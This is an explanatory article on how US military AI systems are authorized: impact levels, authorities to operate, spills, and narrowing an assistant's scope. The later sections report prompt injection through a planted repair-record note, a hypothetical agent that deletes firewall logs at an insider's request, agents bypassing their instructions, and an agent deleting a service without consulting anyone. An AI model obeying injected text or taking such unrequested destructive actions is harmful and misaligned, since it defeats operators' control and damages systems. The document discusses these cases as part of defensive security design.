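# Accreditation and scoped deployment of AI systems in military settings

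## What must be approved before a military uses an AI system

Armed forces approve an AI system in several steps before their people may use it for real work. In the US Department of Defense, whose scheme is the best documented, officials separately determine whether a given kind of data may be in the system, whether the system may run on a given network, whether people may use it for a given task, and who makes decisions about its output. Different officials make these determinations using different evidence, so a system approved by one official may still lack permission from another.

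For data, the impact level grades a cloud service by the most sensitive information it may hold. For the system, the authority to operate is a named official's decision to accept the risk of running it in a specific setting. The scope of an approved use sets written limits on the task, users, data, tools, connections and destination of the output. Command authority, an officer's legal power to direct forces, determines who decides.

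Public statements tend to run these together. In December 2025 the Department opened GenAI.mil, its shared platform for commercial generative AI. The launch announcement from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Department's shared AI programs, was CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). It described every tool on the platform as certified for Impact Level 5, "making them secure for operational use". But an impact level only grades where data may sit. It has no bearing on whether a particular operation should rely on a chatbot's answer. (The "War Department" of the title is the same Department of Defense, which has used the second name since an executive order of September 2025.)

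The vocabulary adds to the confusion. "Accreditation" is the older word for what US policy now calls authorization. Until 2014 the Department used a process called "certification and accreditation", in which technical staff certified that a system had its security controls and a senior official accredited it, which meant accepting the remaining risk. The Risk Management Framework (RMF), which replaced this process, renamed the two steps assessment and authorization. The old word is still used. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) uses "RMF accreditation" in one passage and "assessment and authorization" in another. It is published by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for the Department's use of commercial clouds. Press releases and news reports also use "certified" and "cleared", usually with an impact level.

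### An invented example: the supply-planning assistant

The following system is invented but ordinary. An army brigade, a formation of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, wants a software assistant to help plan its supplies. The assistant's first task is to forecast the fuel, food and spare parts each unit will use over the next three days and to draft a delivery schedule. A dozen planners in the brigade's logistics section use it. It works from stock counts, maintenance records, past consumption and road distances, all unclassified, though the law or Department policy protects some of this data. A commercial language model reads the records and writes the draft. A logistics officer corrects and signs the draft, and the assistant cannot send orders to anyone.

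Existing tools already do similar work. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) lists planning and logistics among the unclassified work that the Department's version of ChatGPT supports. The brigade's planners could type their questions into GenAI.mil, but they want the assistant to read the stock database directly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one unnamed official's complaint that GenAI.mil offered no API access, which meant other software could not call its models. An Army program office therefore builds the assistant as a separate application on a commercial cloud.

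Even when every approval for this use is in place, a user can enter data that the system is not authorized to hold. For example, a planner might paste in two paragraphs of the Secret plan for next week's attack to get a better forecast. The task, user and machine are unchanged and the authority to operate still stands, but security staff would call this a spill, and the program office would have to clean it up.

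Suppose a neighboring brigade asks to run a copy of the assistant on its own servers, for the same task and the same kind of data. The existing approval covers that kind of data but not the new installation, because the official who signed the authority to operate accepted the risk of one system, with its particular connections and administrators. Much of the test evidence may carry over, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the risk of the copy.

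Later, the brigade's operations section asks whether the assistant could rank enemy targets, since it is good at ranking deliveries. The program office could rebuild it on a Secret network, find a cloud service with the right impact level and obtain a new authority to operate. Those steps would settle where the targeting data may be stored and whether the installation is secure enough. But nobody would have approved the assistant for ranking targets, and the tests of its fuel forecasts would not show that it does this well. Even if someone widened the approved scope, the ranked list would still be advice. The commander with authority over the strike would decide whether to carry it out, and no security approval transfers that authority to the software or to the logistics officer who used to sign its drafts.

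Anthropic's models met some of the Department's requirements but failed on another. They were already running on its classified systems when a dispute over permitted uses led the Department to remove them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters including Vincent that about 90% of the work done with them had moved to other suppliers' models by 10 September 2026.

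### Kinds of data and the networks that carry them

Most of what a military office handles is unclassified. Some of it is public, such as a recruiting page. Much more is controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as personnel files or export-controlled technical data, which law or policy requires the government to protect. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, grades classified information by the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to do. The levels, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The test for Secret is "serious damage", and for Top Secret it is "exceptionally grave damage". Special access programs further restrict some classified material to people on a list.

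The Department keeps these classes apart by running separate networks. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries everyday unclassified work, including CUI. SIPRNet carries information classified up to Secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret intelligence. An officer may therefore have two or three computers on one desk.

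| Information | Usual network | Cloud impact level |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Open internet, NIPRNet | IL2 |
| Controlled unclassified (CUI) | NIPRNet | IL4 or IL5 |
| Secret | SIPRNet | IL6 |
| Top Secret | JWICS | None of the four |

Commercial clouds raise a further security problem because they keep military data in a company's buildings. For services that hold only uncontrolled information, DISA's guide lets users connect over the provider's ordinary internet connection, so the Department relies on the same defenses as the provider's other customers. For CUI and Secret data, the Department routes traffic through cloud access points, guarded gateways that in effect extend the military network's boundary around the provider's equipment. A cloud for Secret data must either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. The guide does not cover missions above Secret, which follow other policies,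 far less of which is public.

Because of this separation, approval for one deployment of an AI model does not extend to every deployment under the same name. The Department uses commercial models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, and Vincent notes that the suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the two. The statement "the military uses ChatGPT" therefore does not specify which version it uses, on which network or with which data.

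### Who approves what

The cloud provider runs the data centers, but how much of the security it is responsible for depends on what it sells. Under DISA's guide, a provider that rents out bare computing capacity is responsible for the servers, storage and physical network, while the customer is responsible for the operating systems and applications. When the provider sells a finished application, it is responsible for everything up to and including that application, and the customer remains responsible for the data, the user accounts and any settings it can change.

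The model supplier trains the model and sets the terms on which it sells access. Sometimes it is also the cloud provider, as Google is with Gemini. A deal with a supplier does not by itself give users access to a model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the arrangement on 9 February, but users did not get the product until 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release.

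DISA writes the requirements that cloud services must meet and grants a provisional authorization to those that meet them. The authorization covers hosting at a stated impact level and does not permit any particular use. DISA also publishes configuration guides for individual products, and warns that the existence of a guide does not mean the product is approved for purchase or use.

The mission owner is the program manager who sets up a use of a cloud service and is responsible for it. For the supply assistant, that is the manager in the Army program office. The mission owner writes a business case, chooses a service that holds a provisional authorization, registers the connections the application will make across the military network, and puts each side's security duties into the contract. The mission owner normally also holds the encryption keys to the stored data. After a spill like the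 one above, the mission owner can then make the stray paragraphs unreadable by destroying the right key, without the provider's help. According to the guide, if one key covers too much, destroying it makes good data unreadable too.

The authorizing official can grant the authority to operate, attach conditions to it, refuse it or withdraw it. An application on a commercial cloud inherits the provider's security controls and any risk the provider has left unresolved, so the official accepts that risk as well as the program office's own. The official's work mostly concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability: whether outsiders can read the data, whether anyone can tamper with them, and whether the system is up when people need it. A system can meet all three requirements and still produce inaccurate results, such as a fuel forecast that is wrong by half.

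Responsibility for approving the task is more scattered than for data or networks. Under DISA's guide, each component of the Department, such as the Army or a defense agency, determines what data and missions go to outside cloud providers. The mission owner configures the policy for using a purchased application, and the authorizing official has a say over whether to use a product. There is no equivalent of the provisional authorization for tasks, which would be a single recognized finding that a model is good enough at a given job. The task approval is probably the easiest of the four to skip without noticing.

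The Chief Digital and AI Office leads AI programs that serve the whole Department, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting. In August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 13 November 2026 the Department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), following a presidential order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, the order changes no existing regulation and marks no technical advance.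 The office's programs continue, but it now discloses less about its leadership. Its website lists only two leaders, and spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. This omission is awkward because the approval scheme relies on named people accepting responsibility.

The commander comes last and is responsible for the operation itself. A brigade commander can let a logistics officer sign supply schedules, or can reject the assistant's draft. Decisions to use force are subject to further rules on human judgment, and approving software gives none of the people above any authority over those decisions.

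### GenAI.mil, the largest current case

GenAI.mil opened to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its only product. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest grade for unclassified data, according to the Department's releases as reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

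GenAI.mil's growth has been fast, although the figures come from officials and suppliers and are not fully consistent. DefenseScoop (2026) reported remarks by Michael that about 80,000 people in the Department were using AI in December 2025 and 1.5 million were using GenAI.mil by June. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that on 22 September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title from the Department's top AI officer. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had, so either the 1.7 million was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. The evidence supports only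 an estimate of about 1.7 million users, possibly over 2 million.

The platform also shows that approving a tool is different from approving each task it is used for. Google Cloud supplies the platform with Agent Designer, which lets people without programming skills build AI agents (programs that carry out several steps in a row) by describing them in ordinary language. The company's examples, such as drafting notes before a meeting or breaking a project into a checklist, are fairly harmless. According to CDAO, the workforce had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by June 2026. They all run on a platform approved at Impact Level 5, but that approval is not evidence that anyone has looked at what each agent is for.

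Mazol also said in September that the Department would extend frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, to the classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS and to special access programs. GenAI.mil's existing approvals will not cover this, because Impact Level 5 is limited to unclassified information.

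## Matching the data to an impact level

GenAI.mil's Impact Level 5 comes from a scale that DISA applies to cloud services holding the Department's data, up to Secret. Each level reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable. A program office has to settle the level early because it determines which clouds and models the office can buy and which tasks the finished system can do.

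### The four levels

The table follows the supplier requirements in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), as they stood in January 2025. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government-wide scheme for assessing cloud services. DISA starts from FedRAMP's Moderate or High security controls and adds its own above IL2. The "tiers" in the last row are grades of government background investigation, from Tier 1 to Tier 5.

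| | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data allowed | Public data, and uncontrolled data that need little protection | CUI, and data that directly support military operations | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Classified data up to Secret |
| FedRAMP baseline | Moderate | Moderate with additions, or High | High with additions | High with additions, including controls for classified data |
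| Other customers | Anyone, including the public | Mainly governments and their contractors, with strong virtual separation | Federal agencies only, physically separate from everyone else | Federal agencies only, on dedicated and closed equipment |
| Location | US jurisdiction, though cached copies of nonsensitive data may sit elsewhere | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction, in buildings approved for classified work |
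| Usual connection for Department users | Internet | NIPRNet, through a cloud access point | NIPRNet, through a cloud access point | SIPRNet or another approved circuit |
| Provider's staff | Any nationality, Tier 1 | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, Tier 2 | As IL4, but Tier 4 for access to customer data | US citizens only, Tier 3 or Tier 5 |

IL4 and IL5 both hold CUI. IL5 is for CUI that needs extra protection, either because its owner thinks so or because a law or regulation requires it. IL5 is also the minimum for unclassified national security systems, which are government systems used for intelligence, command of forces, weapons or similar purposes. The authorizing official decides which CUI needs IL5, so two offices can reasonably rate similar records differently.

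The rule on sharing equipment is less settled than the table suggests. One passage of the January 2025 guide allows software to provide the separation from outside customers at all three unclassified levels, but the passage on IL5 requires physical separation from anyone outside the federal government. A note under the IL5 passage says its text is under review. Until DISA resolves this, a program office is safer following the stricter reading.

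A FedRAMP High approval does not by itself make a service IL5, because DISA's additions still apply. At IL2 the two schemes coincide, and a service with FedRAMP Moderate needs no separate written authorization from the Department. Under FedRAMP's new rules, Moderate becomes Class C and High becomes Class D, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A FedRAMP "authorization" becomes a "certification", a word FedRAMP chose to avoid confusion with an authority to operate. Existing approvals move fully to the new rules on 1 January 2027, so for a while documents will use both sets of names.

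There is no level 1 or 3 because DISA merged each into the level above it. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) replaced an earlier six-level scheme, the Cloud Security Model. DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017) explains that level 1 (public information) became part of level 2, level 3 (low-impact CUI) became part of level 4, and the remaining levels kept their numbers. In 2017 all four levels were based on controls for moderate harm, but the 2025 guide bases IL5 and IL6 on controls for high harm, so an IL5 approval from 2017 met a lower standard than one granted now.

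The staff requirements have proved hard to enforce. ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain government computer systems for nearly a decade, supervised by US-based "digital escorts". According to ProPublica, Microsoft devised this arrangement to get around the rule that people handling sensitive data be citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft says it told the Department about the program. Senior officials say they did not know, and Microsoft did not mention foreign engineers in the security plan it submitted in 2025. In September 2025 the Department banned suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems.

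DISA tightened the staff rules further in an edition of the provider guide dated 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post from a company that helps cloud providers prepare for assessment, reports that Tier 3 is now the minimum for staff with system access at IL4, IL5 and IL6. Anyone who can log in must meet that minimum even if escorted, while a janitor in the server room needs only an escort. The new edition counts everyone with access to the systems as an administrator. On that reading, the rule would also cover a model supplier's engineers who debug the service and any reviewers who read prompts flagged by its safety filters.

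### What officials mean by "Impact Level 7"

In May 2026 the Department announced that eight companies would deploy AI in its IL6 and IL7 "network environments". The release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* (2026), does not define IL7, and neither of DISA's January 2025 guides lists it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The term almost certainly means Top Secret networks such as JWICS, and perhaps special access programs, since the Department has said it will extend frontier models to both.

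Unlike the other levels, such as IL5, "IL7" has no published list of controls that an outsider could use to judge a supplier's claim. InfusionPoints, writing after the May announcement, describes a provider guide whose requirements still cover IL4 to IL6.

The rules for Top Secret systems are separate from the impact levels. DISA refers anyone who needs a cloud above Secret to services that the intelligence agencies have approved. Those agencies' systems follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, which sets out their own process for accepting risk. Special access programs follow a separate manual, the Joint Special Access Program Implementation Guide. Both draw on the same catalog of controls for national security systems that DISA uses for IL6, so the security measures probably differ less than the paperwork. A claim that a model is "approved for IL7" doesn't identify which network it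 runs on, which official accepted the risk, or which of these policies applied.

### Choosing a level

The mission owner categorizes the data and proposes an impact level. For CUI, the authorizing official makes the final decision.

1. List everything the system will take in, keep or put out, including temporary copies, logs and backups.
2. Look for anything that fixes a minimum. Secret data need IL6, data from an unclassified national security system need at least IL5, and CUI needs at least IL4.
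3. Rate each item for the harm that disclosure, corruption or loss would do. In the federal standard that DISA adopted, "low" means a limited adverse effect on operations, assets or people, "moderate" a serious one, and "high" a severe or catastrophic one.
4. Rate the combinations of items that a user could see together.
5. Take the highest result. The controls at IL2 and IL4 suit data rated up to moderate for disclosure and corruption, while those at IL5 and IL6 suit high ratings.

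DISA asks mission owners to emphasize integrity and availability in their assessment. Even a public data set can need strong protection if a false entry in it would send a convoy to the wrong place.

The levels treat loss differently from disclosure and corruption, setting no availability standard of their own beyond the FedRAMP baseline. Two IL5 services may therefore differ a good deal in how often they are down. The mission owner has to compare the services' stated availability ratings and write any further requirement into the contract. The 2017 guide gives the example of requiring the provider to coordinate maintenance four weeks ahead and take the system down for no more than four hours a month.

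Some CUI, such as personal and medical records, may require a privacy assessment in addition to the provisional authorization, even in a cloud at the right impact level.

DISA recommends matching the service to the actual risk, although a higher level can also hold less sensitive data. Putting everything at IL6 would have practical drawbacks. An IL6 cloud runs on separate equipment, so someone has to install each new model version there as well. Its users need access to a Secret network. A delivery schedule drafted there could reach a truck driver's unclassified tablet only through a controlled transfer, in which someone checks that nothing classified goes with it.

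### Prompts, logs, weights and answers

DISA wrote its guides for cloud services in general, so a program office has to work out how they apply to a language model. The list in step 1 is longer than it would be for an ordinary database, and some entries are easy to miss.

A prompt is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing in it. Most of the supply assistant's prompt comes from the stock database, not the planner. In a technique called retrieval, the software searches the database, copies the records it finds into the request, and sends the whole text to the model. The model may therefore receive far more than the planner typed or will see in the answer. The program office should rate everything the search can reach, even if the records it usually returns are harmless.

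Under DISA's guide, the Department owns whatever its users place or create in the service, and the provider may not mine that data for purposes outside the contract. But the provider owns the logs it generates about use of the service, unless the contract provides otherwise. An ordinary application's log might record that a user opened a file at 09:14, while a language model's log may contain the full text of the prompt and the answer. A log with that text is a second copy of the data, so it needs the same impact level wherever the provider sends it, including to a monitoring system that serves other customers. The contract should specify whether such text counts as the provider's log or the Department's data.

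Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from a new task, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, so a program office that fine-tunes on Secret reports should treat the resulting weights as Secret and keep them at IL6, even if the original model is free to download. If a model has been trained on a spilled record, the reliable remedy is to discard that version of the weights and train again without the record. Destroying an encryption key, the usual way to clean up after a spill, does not remove what the model has learned.

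A model's answers are the hardest item to rate because they may combine facts. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a relationship that meets the test for classification and that no single item shows. Security staff call this problem aggregation, and it predates AI. An older database produces a fixed set of reports that a security officer can review once, but a model can combine any records it can access in response to any question, so no sample of answers covers all the combinations. It is safer to rate the records by what they could reveal when combined, and to keep separate any that must not be combined.

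A planner who notices a worrying combination usually lacks the authority to classify it. Under the order, the planner must protect the text as if it were classified and send it to an agency with that authority, which has 30 days to decide.

### Rating the supply assistant's data

Suppose the program office considers three data sets for the brigade's assistant. The first is a table of distances from a public road map. The second holds each unit's stock counts, past consumption and repair records. The planners have also asked for a third, which lists the places and dates at which trucks will meet units in the field over the next three days, but not the unit names or loads.

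| Data set | Disclosure | Corruption | Loss | Level on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road distances | Low | Moderate | Low | IL2 |
| Stock, consumption and repair records | Moderate | High | Moderate | IL5 |
| Field delivery points | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | IL4 |

The stock records need IL5 because of the corruption column. As CUI they would need only IL4, and their disclosure would be serious but not catastrophic. But if an intruder lowered a battalion's recorded fuel use by a fifth, the forecast would fall too, and the logistics officer might well sign a schedule that looked normal. The battalion could then run out of fuel in contact with the enemy.

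The office might also reach IL5 by deciding that the assistant is a national security system, though that is arguable. The legal definition includes systems critical to military missions, but that part of it exempts routine business applications, including logistics. The assistant's work is hardly routine when it supplies a brigade in combat, though much of its peacetime work is routine.

Combining the delivery points with the stock records can raise the impact level they need. On its own, the list of delivery points shows a few dozen parking areas and crossroads. Combined with the stock records, it could show that two tank battalions are collecting three times their usual fuel near one bridge on Thursday. The brigade's classification guide lists what is classified and at which level. If it makes the place and time of a build-up before an attack Secret, the combined data needs IL6, although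 neither data set does alone.

The program office therefore leaves the delivery points out. The assistant plans deliveries as far as the brigade's permanent depots, and a logistics officer plans the last leg on a SIPRNet computer. This is somewhat less convenient for the planners, but it keeps the assistant at IL5, where a dozen people can use it at their ordinary desks.

### How a limit on data limits the tasks

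An impact level restricts an assistant's tasks only indirectly, by limiting which data it can use. At IL2 an assistant can summarize published regulations. At IL4 or IL5 it can also draft supply schedules, sort personnel files or compare contract bids. Work on current operations mostly requires IL6 or a Top Secret network.

The brigade's request to rank enemy targets fails at this point, before anyone asks whether the model would be good at it. The ranking would use intelligence reports on where enemy units are and the plan for the attack, and in this brigade both are Secret. Nobody may lawfully put them into an IL5 system. A better model would not change that, nor would a record of excellent fuel forecasts. (Some information about possible targets is unclassified, such as commercial satellite pictures, but a ranking that left out the intelligence and the plan would be of little use to the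 commander.)

Rewording does not get around the limit either. Under Executive Order 13526, a paraphrase of classified information carries the classification of the original. An officer who replaced place names with letters and asked the assistant to rank "Site A" and "Site B" would therefore still be entering classified information. Likewise, a model's summary of a Secret report is Secret, even if no sentence in it matches the source. To use the content at IL5, the officer would need a version that an official with the proper authority had declassified or confirmed to be unclassified.

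The limit applies to the data, not the subject. The operations section could test a ranking method at IL5 on an invented enemy in an invented country, as long as nobody built the exercise from the real plan. The staff might learn something about the model from such a trial, but the trial wouldn't authorize them to use the model on real targets.

Moving to IL6 would remove only the data obstacle. An impact level is based on security checks, so it does not show that the model's answers are accurate or that the model suits the task. It also does not make a use legal. Searching personnel files for a purpose that privacy law forbids is still illegal on an IL5 system.

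### When data reach the wrong system

Under the definition DISA uses, a spill is a security incident that moves classified information or CUI onto a system not authorized to hold it. In the simplest case, the planner from the first section pastes part of a Secret plan into an IL5 tool. A contractor who copies real stock records, which are CUI, to a company laptop to test prompts also causes a spill. DISA warns mission owners not to let outside developers store CUI at IL2 or take it to their corporate networks.

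The planner may realize they caused a spill, or a colleague may spot "(S)", the mark for Secret, at the start of a paragraph in a draft. Software can search for such marks, but it will miss text that someone has retyped without them. Aggregation is even harder to catch, because the classified statement may first appear in the model's answer, even though no one pasted anything that looked wrong. DISA expects the mission owner to detect most spills, since a provider often cannot see what its customers store.

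The mission owner must then immediately report the spill through military channels, and a provider that finds a spill must immediately tell the mission owner. The planner should stop work and call the security office, but should not forward the text to ask whether it is classified, because that makes another copy.

The next step is to find the existing copies. On an office computer, technicians would traditionally take the disk out of service and wipe it. In a shared cloud, the provider's software spreads data across many disks and moves it between them, and other customers need those disks to keep running. So where the mission owner controls the storage, DISA requires the data to be erased by destroying the encryption keys for the original, the backups and the mirrored copies. Text in a running server's memory is not encrypted and must be removed separately. For the assistant, the search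 would have to include the saved conversation, the prompt logs, any index built for retrieval, and drafts that other planners have already downloaded.

Holding the encryption keys also lets the mission owner clean up a spill without telling the provider that classified text was there. With a finished application such as a chatbot, the mission owner usually lacks that control, so the provider must supply tools for erasing individual files or records and a plan for dealing with spills. If the text was stored unencrypted, the mission owner has to assess how likely it is that someone could recover it, and may have to ask the provider for help, which would disclose the spill.

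Meanwhile, security staff try to establish who could have read the text. For an IL5 service, those people include provider staff without a clearance for Secret information, so the commander may have to assume that parts of the plan are no longer secret. The planner may also face penalties under Executive Order 13526, which range from a reprimand to removal or loss of access to classified information and apply to negligent as well as deliberate disclosure.

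## Narrowing the task so that sensitive use can be approved

A spill is easier to clean up when the software can do little with the text. If the assistant keeps no saved conversations and cannot write to shared folders, security staff have fewer copies to find. The same reasoning applies to approval. An authorizing official may have good reason to refuse a language model as a general assistant but accept it for one task, even on more sensitive data.

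The official accepts the risk of a whole system, not just the model in it. A general assistant that can send messages and read a brigade's personnel files, stock records and mail could leak or corrupt any of them, while a tool that turns repair records into a list of spare parts for a clerk can get the list wrong, even though both might use the same model. Narrowing the task affects whether the model should be allowed to read sensitive records at all, but it does not lower the impact level that the data need, so Secret records still need IL6.

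The underlying rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a person or program should have only the access the job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents, which should have only the access the current task needs and get more only by explicit authorization. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), systems rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and estimates of the access a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad.

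Federal security standards are starting to take into account how a system is used as well as what data it handles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalog of security controls that federal agencies use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes separate adaptations of that catalog for systems that generate content, systems that make predictions, single agents and groups of agents.

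In joint guidance announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of five countries take a stricter line on agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that would rule out using an agent on CUI, however narrow its task. Yet the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* advertises agents that turn CUI images into memos, and the National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Department. Most of the agencies' warnings concern systems that plan and act without continuous human intervention, and many of them don't apply to a summarizer that cannot act. The argument for narrowing is therefore easiest to defend if systems that read more sensitive data have less freedom to act on their own.

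### The parts of a scope

A scope has seven parts: the task, the users, the data, the tools, the connections, the destination of the output and the duration.

The task is the hardest of these to enforce, because a language model will respond to almost any request. The surest method is to remove the open chat box. In the supply assistant, a planner would pick units and dates from a form, and the software would build the prompt. A separate program would then check that the answer is a table of units, items, quantities and delivery times, and discard anything else. This would block free text, such as an essay about the enemy, but it would not catch a wrong quantity in a correctly formatted table.

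Controlling who uses the system is more familiar work. The program office can tie access to a personal identity card and a list of names, but the list is only useful if someone keeps it short. GenAI.mil's users can share the agents they build with their teams, so an agent may soon have users its builder didn't expect.

The program office limits the assistant's data access by giving it a read-only account on the few database tables it needs, so it cannot change a stock count or open a personnel file. Where different users may see different records, the search must also respect each user's permissions. In *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, Collins (2026) relays a warning from Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions that the model may retrieve a document the analyst is not cleared to read if retrieval does not strictly enforce classification. Wilcom recommends filtering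 by attributes. Each record carries labels, such as its classification, and the software compares them with the user's permissions. The software must remove forbidden records before it builds the prompt, because instructing the model not to reveal a record it has already read is a much weaker protection.

A tool here is a function that other software carries out at the model's request, such as querying a database or sending an email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, so each extra tool gives the agent power whether or not the job requires it. The joint guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions. A fixed list matters more now that agents can discover new tools while they run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436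 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Leaving the more powerful tools off an agent's list also removes the need to teach it not to use them unnecessarily. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates agents that select tools with more privileges than the job needs. One remedy it tries is to instruct the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before using a stronger one. Another is further training with the same aim.

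A list of permitted tools is too coarse on its own, because the same tool can do both harmless and harmful things. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check whether each tool call, including its details, falls within what the person delegated. That check would have allowed the patch and refused the deletion.

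Connections are the network routes into and out of the system. The assistant needs a route to the stock database and one to the model, and a firewall can block the rest. Wilcom also recommends keeping the model and the prompts inside the same security enclave as the data. Without an outside connection, the system cannot send records to outsiders, though it can still produce a bad answer.

Where the output goes determines who relies on it. The assistant writes to one draft folder, and the transport units' software accepts a schedule only after a logistics officer has signed it. The software has to check for the signature, because otherwise a busy planner will eventually forward an unsigned draft.

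Finally, the approval should have an end date. The program office can set accounts to expire on that date, and the joint guidance goes further and recommends credentials that expire when each job is complete. In another of its scenarios, an organization reviews a procurement agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust that agent's output, and an attacker who gets into one minor tool gains all the access that nobody has reviewed since.

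### Limits in software and limits on paper

Software enforces some limits on use, but others exist only in a memo or user agreement, including one of the Navy's rules for GenAI.mil. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a 28 January memorandum that acknowledges the platform's approval for CUI but prohibits protected health information and personally identifiable information on it. The platform accepts uploads of documents and images. A sailor could therefore break the rule by uploading a duty roster with birth dates, even if no software blocks the upload.

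Instructions to the model work more like a user agreement than a software setting, because the model may fail to follow them. They are easy to misclassify because they sit inside the software. The joint guidance warns that agents may bypass such instructions to reach their objectives. A program office that writes "never discuss targets" in the system prompt should therefore treat that instruction as a request.

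Even good software limits leave gaps that only rules and supervision can cover.

| Part of the scope | Limit in software | What a user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Form in place of a chat box | Apply a permitted answer to another purpose |
| Users | Card login and a list of names | Run a request for a colleague who is not listed |
| Data | Read-only account, filtered records | Combine an answer with facts from elsewhere |
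| Tools | Fixed list, checked at each call | Ask an administrator to add one |
| Connections | Blocked network routes | Carry a printout to another office |
| Destination | Signature before release | Retype a draft into a briefing |
| Duration | Accounts that expire | Renew without a fresh look |

Most of the gaps concern what people do with the system's output, and in military work the output is often the part that matters most. Software is poor at limiting how people use that output, although it is good at limiting what goes into a model.

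The Singapore Consensus says that whoever controls the product that users see should isolate the agent while it runs. For the supply assistant, that is the Army program office, working with its cloud provider. On a shared platform such as GenAI.mil, a brigade gets only the technical limits the platform offers and has to write rules for whatever they don't cover.

### Why a narrower task carries less risk

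A narrow tool exposes less data. If the assistant can read only stock, consumption and repair records, it cannot reveal a soldier's medical history, even if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. Its logs also contain less data, so a stolen log does less damage.

Narrowing the task also gives an attacker fewer ways in. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Surapani and colleagues describe this as borrowed authority, since the model acts on untrusted text with the permissions of the person who asked for help. An attacker could plant a sentence in the notes field of a repair record that the supply assistant reads. The sentence might still distort a forecast, but it could not make the assistant email the stock records to anyone. An assistant that can both read incoming email and send it lacks this protection.

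Narrowing the task makes testing easier because there are fewer conditions to cover. Suppose the assistant handles three kinds of supply for six types of unit in four seasons. A test team can try all 72 combinations many times. An open chat box has no fixed set of combinations, so the team can only test a sample of the questions users might ask, and users will ask others.

The harm from a single error is usually smaller as well. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a reported case in which Kiro, an Amazon agent, chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again. It did so without consulting anyone, causing a 13-hour outage. A read-only tool that made the same error could only have recommended the deletion.

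Mistakes in a narrow task can still cause serious harm. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a planned small-scale trial of an Air Force system that helps decide how to classify information. The task is well defined, but if the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the Department's original classification decisions. A mistake could then expose a plan or keep a warning from reaching an ally.

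Review is easier when every output has the same form. A logistics officer who signs a schedule each morning can compare it with the previous day's and will probably notice if one battalion's fuel has halved. A supervisor of a general assistant might see a budget table, then a translation, then a legal summary, and few people can check all three.

### Counting serious errors

A simple product shows how these effects combine:

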